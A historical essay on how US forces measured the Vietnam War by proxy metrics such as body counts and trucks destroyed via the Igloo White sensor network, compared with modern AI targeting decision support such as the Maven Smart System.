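# Sensor-driven targeting in Vietnam and the problem of proxy metrics in AI military decisions

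## Why the United States measured the Vietnam War by numbers

In the Vietnam War, communist North Vietnam and the southern guerrillas whom Americans called the Viet Cong fought the government of South Vietnam and the United States. American combat troops arrived in 1965, and the last left in 1973. During those years, American officials counted many things, including enemy dead, bombing sorties, trucks destroyed and villages judged secure. From late 1967 they also ran a network of electronic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the web of roads and paths through Laos that carried men and supplies from North to South, and sent aircraft to attack what the sensors seemed to detect.

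Armed forces now use artificial intelligence for some of the same work, such as sorting signals and proposing targets, and commanders judge the results partly by numbers. Vietnam is a useful comparison because its records show in unusual detail how a number can rise while what it was meant to measure stays the same.

### No front line to follow

*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured its own progress, begins with the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944. Commanders there could follow the campaign on a map and count the divisions ashore, the towns taken and the phase lines passed (lines drawn beforehand to mark the stages of an advance). When the troops bogged down in July, they counted hedgerows. This was poor progress, but ground taken in France led towards Germany, and everyone from the private to the president could see which way the front was moving.

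Vietnam had no such line, and the enemy could give up a place and have it back a week later. Operation Attleboro, near the Cambodian border in the autumn of 1966, drew in eighteen American and three South Vietnamese infantry battalions, and aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. The Americans reported 1,016 enemy casualties. After the first week of November, the Viet Cong mostly avoided fighting and withdrew towards Cambodia. When the American units left, the Viet Cong came back, and their political hold on the villages was intact.

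Enemy losses were another possible measure of who was winning if control of ground could not show it. In February 1966, at a conference in Honolulu, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, a set of goals for the year. These included increasing the number of people living in secure areas, pacifying more districts, and inflicting losses as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Westmoreland thought inflicting those losses had to come first. This was an attrition strategy, a plan to win by destroying enemy forces faster than the enemy could replace them. It made the body count, the reported number of enemy dead, hard to avoid. As Westmoreland's intelligence chief put it, "To obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to be counted."

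Daddis shows that the army counted much more than bodies, contrary to what many histories claim. Westmoreland's headquarters issued monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports on force ratios, air sorties, weapons losses, road security, population control and much else. In his account, the staff had too many numbers and seldom tied any of them to an objective. Enemy dead made some sense as a measure when the opponent was a North Vietnamese regiment in the mountains, but it was nearly useless for deciding whether the Viet Cong were losing control of a village in the Mekong Delta.

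### The crossover point

The goal of attrition was to reach the crossover point, when enemy losses would exceed enemy replacements. Suppose the enemy has an army of 100,000 men and gains 8,000 a month, 5,000 from the North and 3,000 who join in the South. If the army loses 5,000 men a month, it grows by 3,000. If it loses 8,000, it stays the same size. If it loses 10,000, it shrinks by 2,000 a month and would disappear in a little over four years.

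The southern recruits are invented for the example, but the scale is about right. *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966), a classified study for the Pentagon, used 100,000 men and 5,000 infiltrators a month in its own rough calculation. HistoryNet's *In the war’s biggest operation, Westmoreland won his ‘big unit’ campaign* puts communist battle deaths in 1966 at about 5,000 a month.

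The crossover point depends on the difference between enemy losses and replacements, and the Americans knew neither number well. Suppose the enemy replaces 8,000 men a month and units report 10,000 losses when the true figure is 7,000. The reports would show the enemy past the crossover point and shrinking by 2,000 men a month, when its forces are actually growing by 1,000. Officials knew that the reports ran high. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret internal history of the war, records the optimists' answer that the bias was "reasonably consistent", so the trend still meant something. A consistent bias does preserve a trend, because figures that are all too high by the same proportion still rise when the true figure rises. But to locate the crossover point, officials had to compare losses with replacements, and a consistent exaggeration distorts that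 comparison as much as an erratic one does.

More accurate counts would not have made the idea work, either. Seymour Deitchman was a staff member at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that worked for the Pentagon. In *An Insider's Account*, he recalls arguing in a short 1966 paper that the North Vietnamese and Viet Cong started most of the fighting, so they could choose how many men to lose and keep their losses in balance with recruitment. An enemy who can do that can avoid ever reaching the crossover point. President Lyndon Johnson saw a related difficulty and, according to *Crossover Points*, a history on a veterans' website, asked Westmoreland, "When we add divisions, can't the enemy add divisions?" Westmoreland replied that he could win with a little over two more divisions, though it might take three years or longer.

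### McNamara and systems analysis

McNamara ran the Defense Department from 1961 until February 1968. He had done statistical work for the Army Air Forces in the Second World War and later became president of the Ford Motor Company. At the Pentagon he hired economists and mathematicians, many of whom worked in what became the Office of Systems Analysis. Systems analysis meant comparing the costs and effects of different options numerically. If the air force asked for a hundred more bombers, an analyst would ask what they would add to the existing force and whether another weapon could do the same job for less.

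Popular accounts of the war exaggerate the office's role. It advised McNamara on budgets and the size of forces, but it commanded nobody and chose no targets. Westmoreland's headquarters in Saigon and the military services compiled most of the counts, and several of the office's analysts became sharp critics of the war's figures.

McNamara's reasoning is easiest to see in a memorandum he sent to Johnson in October 1966, reproduced in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, the volume on the air war. The memorandum dealt with Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign against North Vietnam that had begun in March 1965. Attack sorties had risen from about 4,000 a month at the end of 1965 to 12,000. For each additional 1,000 sorties, the United States spent about $20 million and lost four aircraft and four airmen. McNamara weighed this against the military benefit and judged that another 1,000 sorties a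 month, perhaps even another 5,000, no longer made a significant difference to the war, so he advised Johnson to stop increasing the bombing.

So the habit of putting things in numbers sometimes supported restraint rather than more force, as it did here. McNamara could take the cost from the records of aircraft and crews, but he had no unit for the effect. He had to judge it, and on this occasion his judgement was probably sound.

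### The scientists' verdict on the bombing

He had reasons for it. On 29 June 1966 American aircraft began bombing North Vietnam's oil depots, and the deputy commander of the air force in Saigon called the first raid the most important strike of the war. Within a month the raids had reportedly destroyed 70 percent of the country's bulk storage capacity, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a staff study drawn from the Pentagon Papers. North Vietnam adapted by unloading tankers offshore onto barges, bringing in more of its oil in drums, and scattering the drums in small dumps. The flow of men and supplies to the South did not slow. By September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that the strikes had failed.

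While the United States was bombing the depots, a group of university scientists called JASON was studying the bombing as a whole. Its members spent part of each summer on problems for the Defense Department, at that time through the Institute for Defense Analyses. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), forty-seven of them took part in the 1966 study with twenty of the institute's analysts, and they presented their conclusions to McNamara on 30 August.

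They concluded that by July 1966 the bombing had produced "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's capacity to wage and supply the war in the South at its existing scale. North Vietnam was a farming country with little industry worth attacking. The weapons came from the Soviet Union and China and passed through North Vietnam in quantities so small that they took up only a fraction of the capacity of its roads and railways. Intelligence analysts put the damage from the bombing at about $86 million, while Hanoi's allies had sent between $250 million and $400 million in aid in 1965 alone.

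The wording is careful, and later retellings tend to lose the care. The scientists did not find that the bombing had done nothing. It had disrupted transport and forced North Vietnam into a large repair effort, and McNamara himself put the number of people assigned to keep the supply routes open at some 300,000. What they could not find was a sign that any of this had reduced the war in the South. (A second JASON study, in 1967, went further and dropped the word "direct".)

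The scientists' criticism of the method has held up better than any of the figures. They wrote that officials tabulated the physical damage in the North and followed the fighting in the South, but did not examine how the damage affected the fighting. Only broad judgement could connect the damage figures to a policy decision. The scientists saw no firm basis for determining whether any feasible amount of force would achieve the American objectives. John McNaughton, the assistant secretary of defense who oversaw the project, was displeased. He had hoped to learn whether attrition was working, but the scientists told him that the data on casualties and infiltration were too uncertain to determine this. As Deitchman remembers it, McNaughton took this as a failure of the study and not as a reason to rethink the strategy.

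### A barrier of sensors

The scientists also offered an alternative. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, had suggested in January 1966 that the United States build a barrier against infiltration instead of relying on bombing in the North, and McNamara had asked JASON to examine the idea. In the group's design, aircraft would scatter mines and small listening devices across the trails and monitor the barrier, and strike aircraft on call would attack whatever the devices detected. Deitchman and colleagues estimated the running cost at $800 million a year, not counting the aircraft.

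The group that proposed the barrier expected the enemy to learn to fool the sensors, and warned that it would be hard to find out whether the barrier worked. At 5,000 infiltrators a month, the enemy would need twenty months to replace a force of 100,000, and it had probably stored large quantities of supplies in the South. Even a perfect barrier might show no result for months, so Washington might abandon it even though it was working. The enemy might also open other routes, and the Americans might notice too late. Nearly forty years later, Deitchman recalled that the group had given McNamara odds of success of about one in twenty. McNamara decided to try the barrier anyway.

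Most of the senior commanders did not want the barrier. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, had already replied in April 1966 that it would need seven or eight divisions and up to four years, and would tie troops to a static defence when the war called for mobility. His second reply, in September, was more critical. He and Westmoreland had just drafted a strategy that depended on relentless bombing of the North, so he was unlikely to favour a scheme meant as an alternative to more bombing. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a* describes Sharp's list of obstacles as exaggerated. Westmoreland's objection was simpler and harder to dismiss. He argued that a barrier would stop nobody unless soldiers covered it with fire, which could take a battalion every mile or so.

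The position of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, is less clear. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they flatly opposed the first proposal. According to Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, the air force's official history, by the autumn they endorsed the project on condition that its money did not come out of other programmes. On 15 September 1966, without waiting for them, McNamara appointed a general to build the barrier. North Vietnamese artillery fire stopped work early in 1968 along the border between the two Vietnams, where the plan called for manned strongpoints. The electronic part, over the trail in Laos, went into service and guided seven successive bombing campaigns between 1968 and 1972.

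### Trucks destroyed and supplies delivered

Those campaigns were meant to keep supplies from reaching the battlefields of South Vietnam. Because the Americans could not weigh the cargo that arrived, they used the number of trucks destroyed, which airmen could count. That number was a proxy metric, a quantity that people measure because they cannot directly measure what matters.

Military analysts distinguish measures of performance, which count what one's own forces did, from measures of effectiveness, which indicate whether those actions changed the situation as intended. Sorties flown, targets struck and trucks destroyed are measures of performance, while supplies delivered is a measure of effectiveness. The oil strikes scored well on performance but not on effectiveness, since they destroyed 70 percent of the storage without causing a shortage at the front.

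Even when every report is accurate, the number of trucks destroyed can rise while more supplies reach the enemy. Suppose 1,000 trucks set out one month, each carrying four tons, and aircraft destroy 100. The other 900 deliver 3,600 tons. The next month the enemy sends 1,500 trucks and loses 300, so 1,200 get through with 4,800 tons. Aircraft have destroyed three times as many trucks, but the enemy has received a third more supplies.

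To check a report or a prediction, a commander needs ground truth, meaning independent evidence of what happened. A patrol that finds the burnt-out truck can provide it for a single strike. Checking the flow of supplies would take something like the enemy's own records. The Americans had little of either kind of evidence in Laos.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to track once people or machines are pushed to maximize it. Crews whose commanders grade them on how many trucks they destroy have reason to hunt wherever trucks are easiest to hit, even if those trucks are driving home empty. They also have reason, when unsure, to count a fire seen through trees at night as a destroyed truck. Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues include the Vietnam body count among their examples in *Goodhart's Law*, a report from the defence research organisation CNA. They explain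 that the problem is common because measures of effectiveness, though hard to manipulate, are hard to obtain and sometimes impossible to define, so analysts settle for measures of performance, which are easy to collect and manipulate.

The modern counterpart is the AI decision support system, which finds, ranks or recommends options, such as targets, for a human who decides. It differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks a target without a person choosing it. A decision support system might sift drone video, satellite images and intercepted calls, then give an officer a list of buildings with a score for each. That score is also a proxy, because the officer needs to know whether a building is a lawful military target today, and the score may reflect only how closely the data resemble past cases that somebody labelled as targets.

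In both periods the work follows the same six steps: signal, target, strike, claimed result, report, decision. A sensor picks up a signal. An analyst or a program interprets it as a truck or a command post and proposes it for attack, which armed forces call target nomination. Aircraft strike the target. Someone then estimates what they hit and with what effect, which is called battle damage assessment, and this estimate is the claimed result. Staff officers add the claims together in a report, and a commander who has seen neither the sensor nor the road decides from that report what to do next.

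## How sensor signals became targets

Igloo White, the air force's sensor network on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, had three parts: the sensors, aircraft that relayed their signals, and a control centre at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand near the border with Laos. A unit called Task Force Alpha ran the centre, which began operating on 1 December 1967.

The air force needed sensors because its crews could seldom see the road. William Sullivan, the American ambassador to Laos, reported in 1965 that trees completely hid all but two short stretches of it, even from a slow helicopter (quoted in Rosenau 2001, *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*). Most trucks also moved at night.

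### Strings of sensors

Most of the sensors were seismic or acoustic. Seismic sensors detected ground vibrations. The most common model was a 31-inch spike that buried itself when it landed and left only its antenna showing, which was shaped to look like a plant. It cost $619 in 1972. An acoustic sensor was a microphone with a radio, and one type hung from the trees by its parachute. It picked up sound from every direction up to a kilometre away, so an analyst who heard an engine had to know the local roads to work out where the truck was. A later model combined the two, so the analyst could turn on the microphone when the ground shook.

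Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of five or six along a road, in the hope that at least three would work. A single sensor showed only that something had shaken the ground or made a noise, but a string could also show movement. If the northernmost sensor registered first and the others followed in order, something was probably driving south. With sensors 200 metres apart, a truck travelling at 15 km/h would reach the next one every 48 seconds. Thunder would be more likely to set off the whole string at once.

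The first sensors transmitted until their batteries ran out. From October 1968, operators could control newer sensors by radio. A sensor could transmit immediately, count signals silently until an operator requested the total, or stay on for a longer period. This saved power, but analysts had to judge when trucks were likely to come.

Accounts differ greatly on the system's size. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a network of some 20,000 sensors, while Nalty puts the number in the field at a little over 800 in the dry season of 1970–71, up from about 700 a year earlier. The larger figure is probably a running total, since *Igloo White*, a fact sheet from the National Museum of the United States Air Force, gives it as the number dropped in Laos and adds that 80 percent worked after landing. If each sensor lasted 45 to 60 days, crews had to drop between 400 and 530 a month to keep 800 working.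 At that rate they would have used 20,000 in three to four years, roughly the length of the main campaigns.

### From the trail to the screen

The sensors' signals were too weak to reach Thailand, so an EC-121R aircraft circled within range day and night to relay them. Caine (1970), in *Igloo White, July 1968–December 1969*, a wartime air force study, reports that 40 to 60 percent of the data was lost at first because of radio interference, faulty equipment on the aircraft and overloading at the centre. By early 1969 the loss was down to about 17 percent.

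At Nakhon Phanom, two IBM 360/65 computers, among the most powerful then available, stored the position of every sensor and a map of known roads. An analyst pointed a small beam of light at part of the map on a screen, and the computer displayed recent activity from the sensors there. It updated the display every minute and added a summary of the previous half hour. The analyst could ask a colleague to turn on a microphone near the sensors, and could have the computer calculate how many trucks were in a convoy, which way they were going and how fast.

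People still had to decide what the signals meant. Colonel Lee Burcham, who ran targeting at the centre in late 1968, remembered tapes of voices that seemed to come from the trail. Because of radio interference, the voices might have belonged to airmen at another base in Thailand or to the Saigon police.

When analysts thought they had found a convoy, they usually told an airborne command post, a transport aircraft with a team of controllers on board. The controllers sent a gunship or a spotter plane, whose crew searched for the trucks with their own instruments. A truck park or supply dump would still be there the next day, so the centre could propose it as a target to Seventh Air Force headquarters in Saigon, which obtained any clearance it needed from the American embassy in Laos.

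This chain could be too slow for moving trucks. In a test in southern Laos in May 1970, warnings routed through Nakhon Phanom reached the airborne command post an average of 13 minutes after the last truck had left the sensor string. At 15 km/h, a truck covers more than three kilometres in that time.

### Predicting where a convoy would be

Commando Bolt was a procedure for attacking trucks at their predicted location. Task Force Alpha developed it during its first dry-season campaign and used it regularly from November 1969. Each team had three members. An intelligence officer watched the sensors and nominated convoys for attack, and a controller, usually an experienced fighter pilot, directed the aircraft by radio. A technician kept the log and told the airborne command posts about the strikes.

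The teams watched busy roads leading from the mountain passes, where aircraft had planted up to four strings of sensors in a row. Staff had already chosen aiming points along these roads and calculated their coordinates for loran. This navigation system finds an aircraft's position by comparing the arrival times of radio signals from ground stations.

Suppose two strings lie 2 km apart and a convoy passes the second one 8 minutes after the first, so its speed is 15 km/h. If the aiming point is 5 km beyond the second string, the convoy should get there 20 minutes later. The controller radios the time and place to an aircraft, and the crew enter them into a small onboard computer, which gives the course, height and speed that will make the bombs explode as the trucks arrive.

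This works only if the trucks keep to the same speed. If a muddy stretch slows them to 12 km/h, they will have gone 4 km when the bombs fall, and the leading truck will be a kilometre short of the aiming point. Even at a steady 15 km/h, a timing error of one minute makes the bombs miss by 250 metres. The coordinates could also be wrong, because the standard maps of southern Laos were off by several thousand metres in places. The air force began correcting the maps in 1970.

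With errors of this size, the air force had little reason to aim at individual trucks. Brigadier General William Evans, who was responsible for the air force's use of sensors, explained at a Pentagon briefing in February 1971 that the devices relied on sound rather than sight and could not locate each truck accurately. Aircraft therefore dropped area weapons "to cover the zone we know the trucks to be in". Air force F-4 fighters scattered bomblets around the aiming point.

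The bomblets made up for some of the error in the prediction, but they seldom wrecked a truck because their fragments were light and mostly damaged tyres, radiators and fuel tanks. Navy and Marine Corps aircraft dropped 500-pound bombs, which could demolish a truck but had to land almost on top of it, and the sensors were not precise enough for that. The A-6, an attack aircraft flown by both services, partly solved this problem. Its radar could pick out moving vehicles, so the crew could find the convoy once they knew roughly where to look from the sensors.

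Near the end of the last campaign, in March 1972, Task Force Alpha tried doing without the prediction. Under Project KISS, short for "kill in selective strings", fighters waited within five minutes' flight of the sensor strings most likely to activate. When the sensors began transmitting, an aircraft bombed the sensors themselves, on the assumption that the trucks were still beside them. With the dry season nearly over, the unit was willing to lose the sensors.

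### What the sensors could not register

Wind, rain, thunder, earth tremors and animals all set off seismic sensors, and frogs were a particular nuisance. In the spring of 1971 Task Force Alpha dropped 44 detectors designed to pick up the electrical ignition of petrol engines, in places where it already had other sensors. Their readings matched those of the other sensors about 80 percent of the time. They registered lightning as trucks and could not detect diesel engines. Comparing one sensor with another was useful, but it did not establish whether trucks were there, since both could be wrong.

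The sensors could also register the same truck more than once. If a driver stopped for fuel or repairs and later passed another string, the centre counted a new truck. Captain Eugene Taylor checked the computer's records for four nights in March 1971 and concluded that at most 59.5 percent of a night's activations came from trucks the centre had not already counted that night. Caine, however, cites a Seventh Air Force study that found that sensor counts closely matched what pilots saw. Both findings can be true, because a string may count the trucks passing it quite accurately while the total for the whole trail includes many of them twice.

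Unknown roads were a more serious problem, because aircraft could plant sensors only where someone suspected traffic. Analysts could find some of these roads by checking for trucks beyond a stretch that bombs had cut. If sensors there still picked up trucks, the enemy had probably built a bypass, and reconnaissance aircraft could photograph the area to look for it. This worked only when the bypass rejoined a road that already had sensors. In the autumn of 1970, Task Force Alpha began laying bands of sensor strings across the natural bottlenecks, including valleys where the enemy might build a road later.

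The road network grew faster than the Americans could map it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, North Vietnamese work crews added a mile or two every day, even during the heaviest bombing. Major General Alton Slay, who directed the Seventh Air Force's operations in the final campaign, said there were "just too many routes and too many bypasses", many of them unknown to his staff.

Much of what moved down the trail did not go by truck. In the rainy season, boats and rivers carried a large share of the cargo. Fuel went through pipelines, which may eventually have stretched for a thousand miles. Troops on foot had their own paths. One defector said that his group of about 300 men had walked and travelled by boat deep into Cambodia without seeing a single tyre track.

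The original plan included sensors and mines against people on foot, but the air force suspended that part early in 1968 for lack of resources. Later models of the microphones could sometimes pick up voices, and in 1971–72 Task Force Alpha planted a dozen strings of them along suspected troop routes. General Lucius Clay, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, still maintained that sensors dropped from the air were "not effective against personnel".

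This made a quiet string hard to interpret. The road might be empty, the sensors might have failed, or the traffic might have moved elsewhere. Sensors often failed. Of the ten groups of sensors that Task Force Alpha had ready for Commando Bolt at the start of the 1971–72 season, only four were fully effective by the end of the year. Analysts therefore needed other evidence. The largest share came from what airmen saw from their aircraft, and photographs, intercepted radio messages and watchers on the ground supplied more.

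### Khe Sanh and the trail

The sensors had their clearest success away from the trail. In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops surrounded Khe Sanh, a Marine Corps base in the north-western corner of South Vietnam, and the Americans diverted sensors from the trail to help defend the base. At first the sensors activated too often for analysts to log every signal, mainly because American bombs and shells were setting them off. The staff then found ways to screen out some of these false signals.

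In its six-month evaluation, the American command in Vietnam called the sensors "instrumental" in directing the air and artillery strikes that broke the siege. The command had an interest in praising its own system. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the marines, who had strongly opposed the barrier the equipment was meant for, agreed that the sensors had tracked the enemy very effectively. It is harder to establish how much the sensors added to such heavy bombardment.

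The sensors were better suited to Khe Sanh than to the trail. An army besieging a base has to stay near it, so the Americans knew which ground to cover. Artillery could fire without waiting for aircraft to arrive. The targets were groups of men in the open or in trenches, and area weapons are more useful against them than against trucks.

Opinions of Commando Bolt were much less favourable, though they varied. General William McBride, who had once commanded Task Force Alpha, watched the centre during the 1970–71 season and was impressed. He judged that it was locating and tracking trucks within five minutes, and he wanted to use the procedure more. Colonel Thomas Mathews, one of the unit's last commanders, considered it a research project. He thought the chance of putting bombs close enough to a truck was "extremely small", because the sensors had to be in exactly the right place and the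 trucks had to keep a constant speed. Slay said in 1972, "I don't think that anyone can prove that we killed a single truck" with it.

McBride, Mathews and Slay may all have been right, because McBride was talking about detection and the other two were talking about hits. Even if Slay was right, Commando Bolt may have destroyed some trucks. The strikes took place at night, often through haze or cloud, and crews could see flashes but rarely tell what had caused them. Seventh Air Force analysts still credited the attacks with destroying or damaging hundreds of trucks.

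The sensors were probably more useful for deciding where a crew should search. Lieutenant Colonel Loyd King, who flew a gunship in the last campaign, said that the centre gave him one or two good targets on an average night. Once it told him to look for ten trucks on a ten-mile stretch of road, and he found all ten with his aircraft's own instruments. If a tip was wrong, King lost some time but didn't bomb the forest, as crews did in Commando Bolt when a prediction was wrong.

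### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American AI decision support system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to identify objects in drone video with software. The system's work can be divided into steps much like those at Nakhon Phanom.

The system puts data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports on a shared map. Computer-vision models trained on labelled images mark things that look like vehicles, launchers or buildings of military interest. An operator can nominate any of these detections as a target. The software helps rank the nominations by the commander's priorities and proposes a weapon for each, based on what is available and within range. An officer with the necessary authority then approves or rejects each strike.

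Igloo White had a version of most of these steps. The sensors and the computer detected convoys, the intelligence officer nominated them as targets, and the controller matched them with whatever suitable aircraft were nearby. The team had little need to rank targets, because one convoy looked much like another on the screen. Maven can bring many kinds of target into a single list, so ranking matters more.

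The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She reported that the army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, could match the output of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of the more than 2,000 that cell had needed. If the comparison is fair, Maven saves a huge amount of labour, but exercises in which a wrong target harms no one don't show that the 20 people chose their targets as well as the earlier cell had.

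Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts in the same corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. The models may well have improved since then. Like the frogs, snow is an ordinary part of the environment where the system has to work, and it can make the system much less accurate.

American forces said they had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. The figure is a measure of performance, and it is a poor guide to how long anyone spent examining each target, because armed forces prepare many targets months or years before a war. It also doesn't show how many of the targets Maven had found or nominated.

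The role of language models, AI that reads and writes text, is even less clear. In November 2024 Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon announced that they would make Anthropic's Claude models available to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir's software. During the war Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, said publicly that his staff used AI tools to sift data and that people made the final decisions about what to strike.

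News reports, citing unnamed sources, went further and said that Claude was being used inside Maven to help propose and rank targets. This may be true, but it would not show that a language model picked out any particular building, or that the pace of the first day depended on the model. To establish either claim, investigators would need system logs that show what the model suggested and what people did with its suggestions.

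### Better cameras, the same blind spots

Maven can cover far more ground than Igloo White could, but it still depends on where people point the cameras and what they have trained the models to recognize. A model trained to find missile launchers will not detect one inside a tunnel, and it may miss a new type that looks unlike its training examples. An empty area on the map can therefore mean that nothing is there, that nobody has looked, or that the model missed something in the images. Analysts at Nakhon Phanom faced much the same uncertainty when a string of sensors sent no signals.

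Imagery, unlike the sensors in Laos, lets an officer look at a proposed target before approving it and may later show whether the weapon hit. But a picture of a roof does not show who is under it, and the building's use may have changed since the picture was taken.

In Commando Bolt, much of the error was the distance between the aiming point and the trucks, which the air force tried to cover with bomblets. A modern guided weapon can land within a few metres of its coordinates, which removes most of that error. But it can hit a building just as accurately when someone has chosen the wrong one, as the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab showed.

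The models' mistakes are also harder to trace. When an analyst at Nakhon Phanom reported a convoy, a colleague could check that the sensors had activated in order and at sensible intervals, and could repeat the calculation on paper. A computer-vision model learns its own patterns from thousands of images, and may give a detection a score of 90 percent without showing which features produced it. The score may also be unreliable in weather or terrain missing from the training data.

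## How strikes became a count of trucks destroyed

Patrols could seldom reach the Ho Chi Minh Trail after a night attack, so the crews had to judge what they had hit. They reported flashes, fires and secondary explosions, which are later blasts suggesting that the bombs had set off fuel or ammunition. Analysts at Seventh Air Force headquarters used a list of criteria to classify the trucks in these reports as destroyed or damaged. The total of truck kills, which officials and critics argued over, included both categories.

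### What counted as destroyed

The criteria for counting a truck as destroyed changed during the war. In the first dry-season campaign (1968–69), analysts counted a truck as destroyed if a single 20-millimetre shell from a gunship had stopped it, whether or not it burned. Nalty calls this "a dubious proposition at best". If a bomb blast turned a truck over, analysts counted it only as damaged, which was usually correct because mechanics could probably repair it. By November 1971, a truck had to explode or catch fire to count as destroyed.

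The later rule was stricter, but crews still had to apply it from thousands of feet up, in the dark. Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Negus, a gunship pilot, was sure that his crew had set trucks alight because he had seen the "big monster bonfires", but he admitted that the next day's reconnaissance flight usually found nothing. He thought the North Vietnamese had repaired the trucks or cleared the wrecks away. Another gunship pilot had seen an aerial photograph, taken less than an hour after an attack, in which somebody was already changing a truck's tyres. If repairs explain the missing wrecks, aircraft could "kill" the same truck several times.

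In the autumn of 1971, Leonard Sullivan, a senior Pentagon research official, wrote that if the claims were right, photographs should have shown at least ten wrecked trucks for every mile of road and trail. The air force had by then claimed about 37,000 trucks in three dry seasons, and intelligence analysts soon put the road network at some 3,300 miles, which makes about 11 trucks a mile. Many of those trucks were only damaged, so fewer wrecks would be expected, but the photographs showed far fewer than the claims implied. Sullivan also doubted that the 20- and 40-millimetre cannon on most gunships could destroy a truck even with a direct hit.

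Sullivan did not conclude that the attacks were useless. A truck has a radiator, a petrol tank and rubber tyres, so it is fairly easy to put out of action for a while. He suggested reading the air force's "damaged/destroyed" as "disabled", and had high confidence in the figures when read that way. He argued that a disabled truck was more of a burden than a destroyed one, since the enemy had to repair it and keep a spare to do its work in the meantime. This reading is sensible, but it changes what the total means. A count of 20,000 could then represent 4,000 trucks disabled five times each, rather than 20,000 trucks that the enemy had to replace.

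### The 1970–71 dry season

The Seventh Air Force made its largest claim for the campaign of 10 October 1970 to 30 April 1971, when it reported 20,926 trucks destroyed or damaged, about twice as many as in the previous dry season. It credited 12,741 of them, or 61 percent, to the AC-130, a transport aircraft converted into a gunship with side-firing cannon. The AC-130 carried a television camera that worked in very low light and an infrared sensor that picked up heat, so its crews could see far more than the pilot of a fast jet could.

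During the campaign, AC-130 crews tried to document their claims on videotape. Photo interpreters who examined the tapes could confirm no more than half of the reported hits. If that held for all the AC-130 claims, it would leave about 6,370 confirmed hits, and a hit did not necessarily destroy the truck. The unconfirmed hits were not necessarily misses, though, because fires and exploding ammunition blinded both the camera and the infrared sensor. The most successful attacks may therefore have been among the hardest to confirm.

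Analysts at Task Force Alpha estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time. Between 50 and 60 percent, or roughly 1,700 to 2,000, were on the road each night. Over the campaign's 203 days, the claims average 103 trucks a day, about one in every 18 on the road. That rate is believable for a single night, but over the whole campaign it adds up to six times the fleet, which means North Vietnam would have had to repair or replace every truck on the trail about once a month.

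In April 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote that the number of trucks claimed over the past year greatly exceeded the number that the American embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. The staff added that most officials, "even Air Force officers", took about 30 percent off the figures. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that took off 75 percent. The air force later revised its criteria and removed about 1,500 trucks from the season's total.

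| Version of the 1970–71 figure | Trucks destroyed or damaged | Days needed to equal the fleet of 3,375 |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 20,926 | 33 |
| After the air force revised its criteria | about 19,400 | 35 |
| Original claim less 30 percent | about 14,650 | 47 |
| Original claim less 75 percent | about 5,230 | 131 |

Even the lowest figure is more than one and a half times the size of the fleet, so the attacks may have hurt the North Vietnamese badly even if three-quarters of the claims were false. But nobody had measured the error the discounts were supposed to correct. The 30 percent was a rule of thumb, and the magazine calls the 75 percent arbitrary. A flat discount also reduces all claims by the same share, whether a gunship crew watched a truck burn on television or a fighter pilot glimpsed a flash while pulling away, so it could not help a commander decide which aircraft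 to send.

The claims for different years are also hard to compare. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005) lists about 6,000 trucks for the 1968–69 dry season, 10,000 for 1969–70, 20,000 for 1970–71 and 10,000 for 1971–72. Several factors could have contributed to the fall in the last season. Aircraft flew fewer sorties, clouds hid the road for much of the season, and anti-aircraft missiles drove the gunships away from some of the busiest stretches. By then, a truck also had to burn or explode to count as destroyed. The totals don't show how much each factor contributed, so the campaign had not necessarily become half as effective.

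### Truck imports as a check

North Vietnam made few if any trucks, so its imports could be used to check the claims. For a time, American intelligence kept a running balance, adding imported trucks and subtracting those reported destroyed. In late 1968 it realised that the Soviet Union and eastern Europe could build an estimated 50,000 trucks a month, far more than aircraft could destroy. After that the air force tended to compare trucks reported destroyed with trucks sighted, although it still had detailed import figures. This was reasonable for planning attacks, since bombing could not exhaust the supply, but it removed a useful test of the claims. In the Defense Intelligence Agency's model, North Vietnam ran out of trucks fourteen times in 1969, even though the agency used lower estimates of losses than the air force did.

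The best defence of the claims also relies on import figures. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the air force historian Eduard Mark, who found "a rough correspondence" between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the air force said it had destroyed in Laos. He did not think this proved the claims, but he saw no discrepancy large enough to dismiss them at the outset.

The air force's claims come closest to North Vietnam's truck imports when damaged trucks are left out. The air force claimed 4,356 trucks destroyed in the 1968–69 dry season and 6,428 in 1969–70, while North Vietnam imported fewer than 6,000 a year. In 1970–71 the air force claimed nearly 10,000 destroyed, and the match is much weaker. Sullivan, writing that autumn, complained that intelligence estimates had shown "for the umpteenth time" that North Vietnam was importing fewer trucks than the air force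 claimed to have killed. Mark wrote decades later and may have had better figures.
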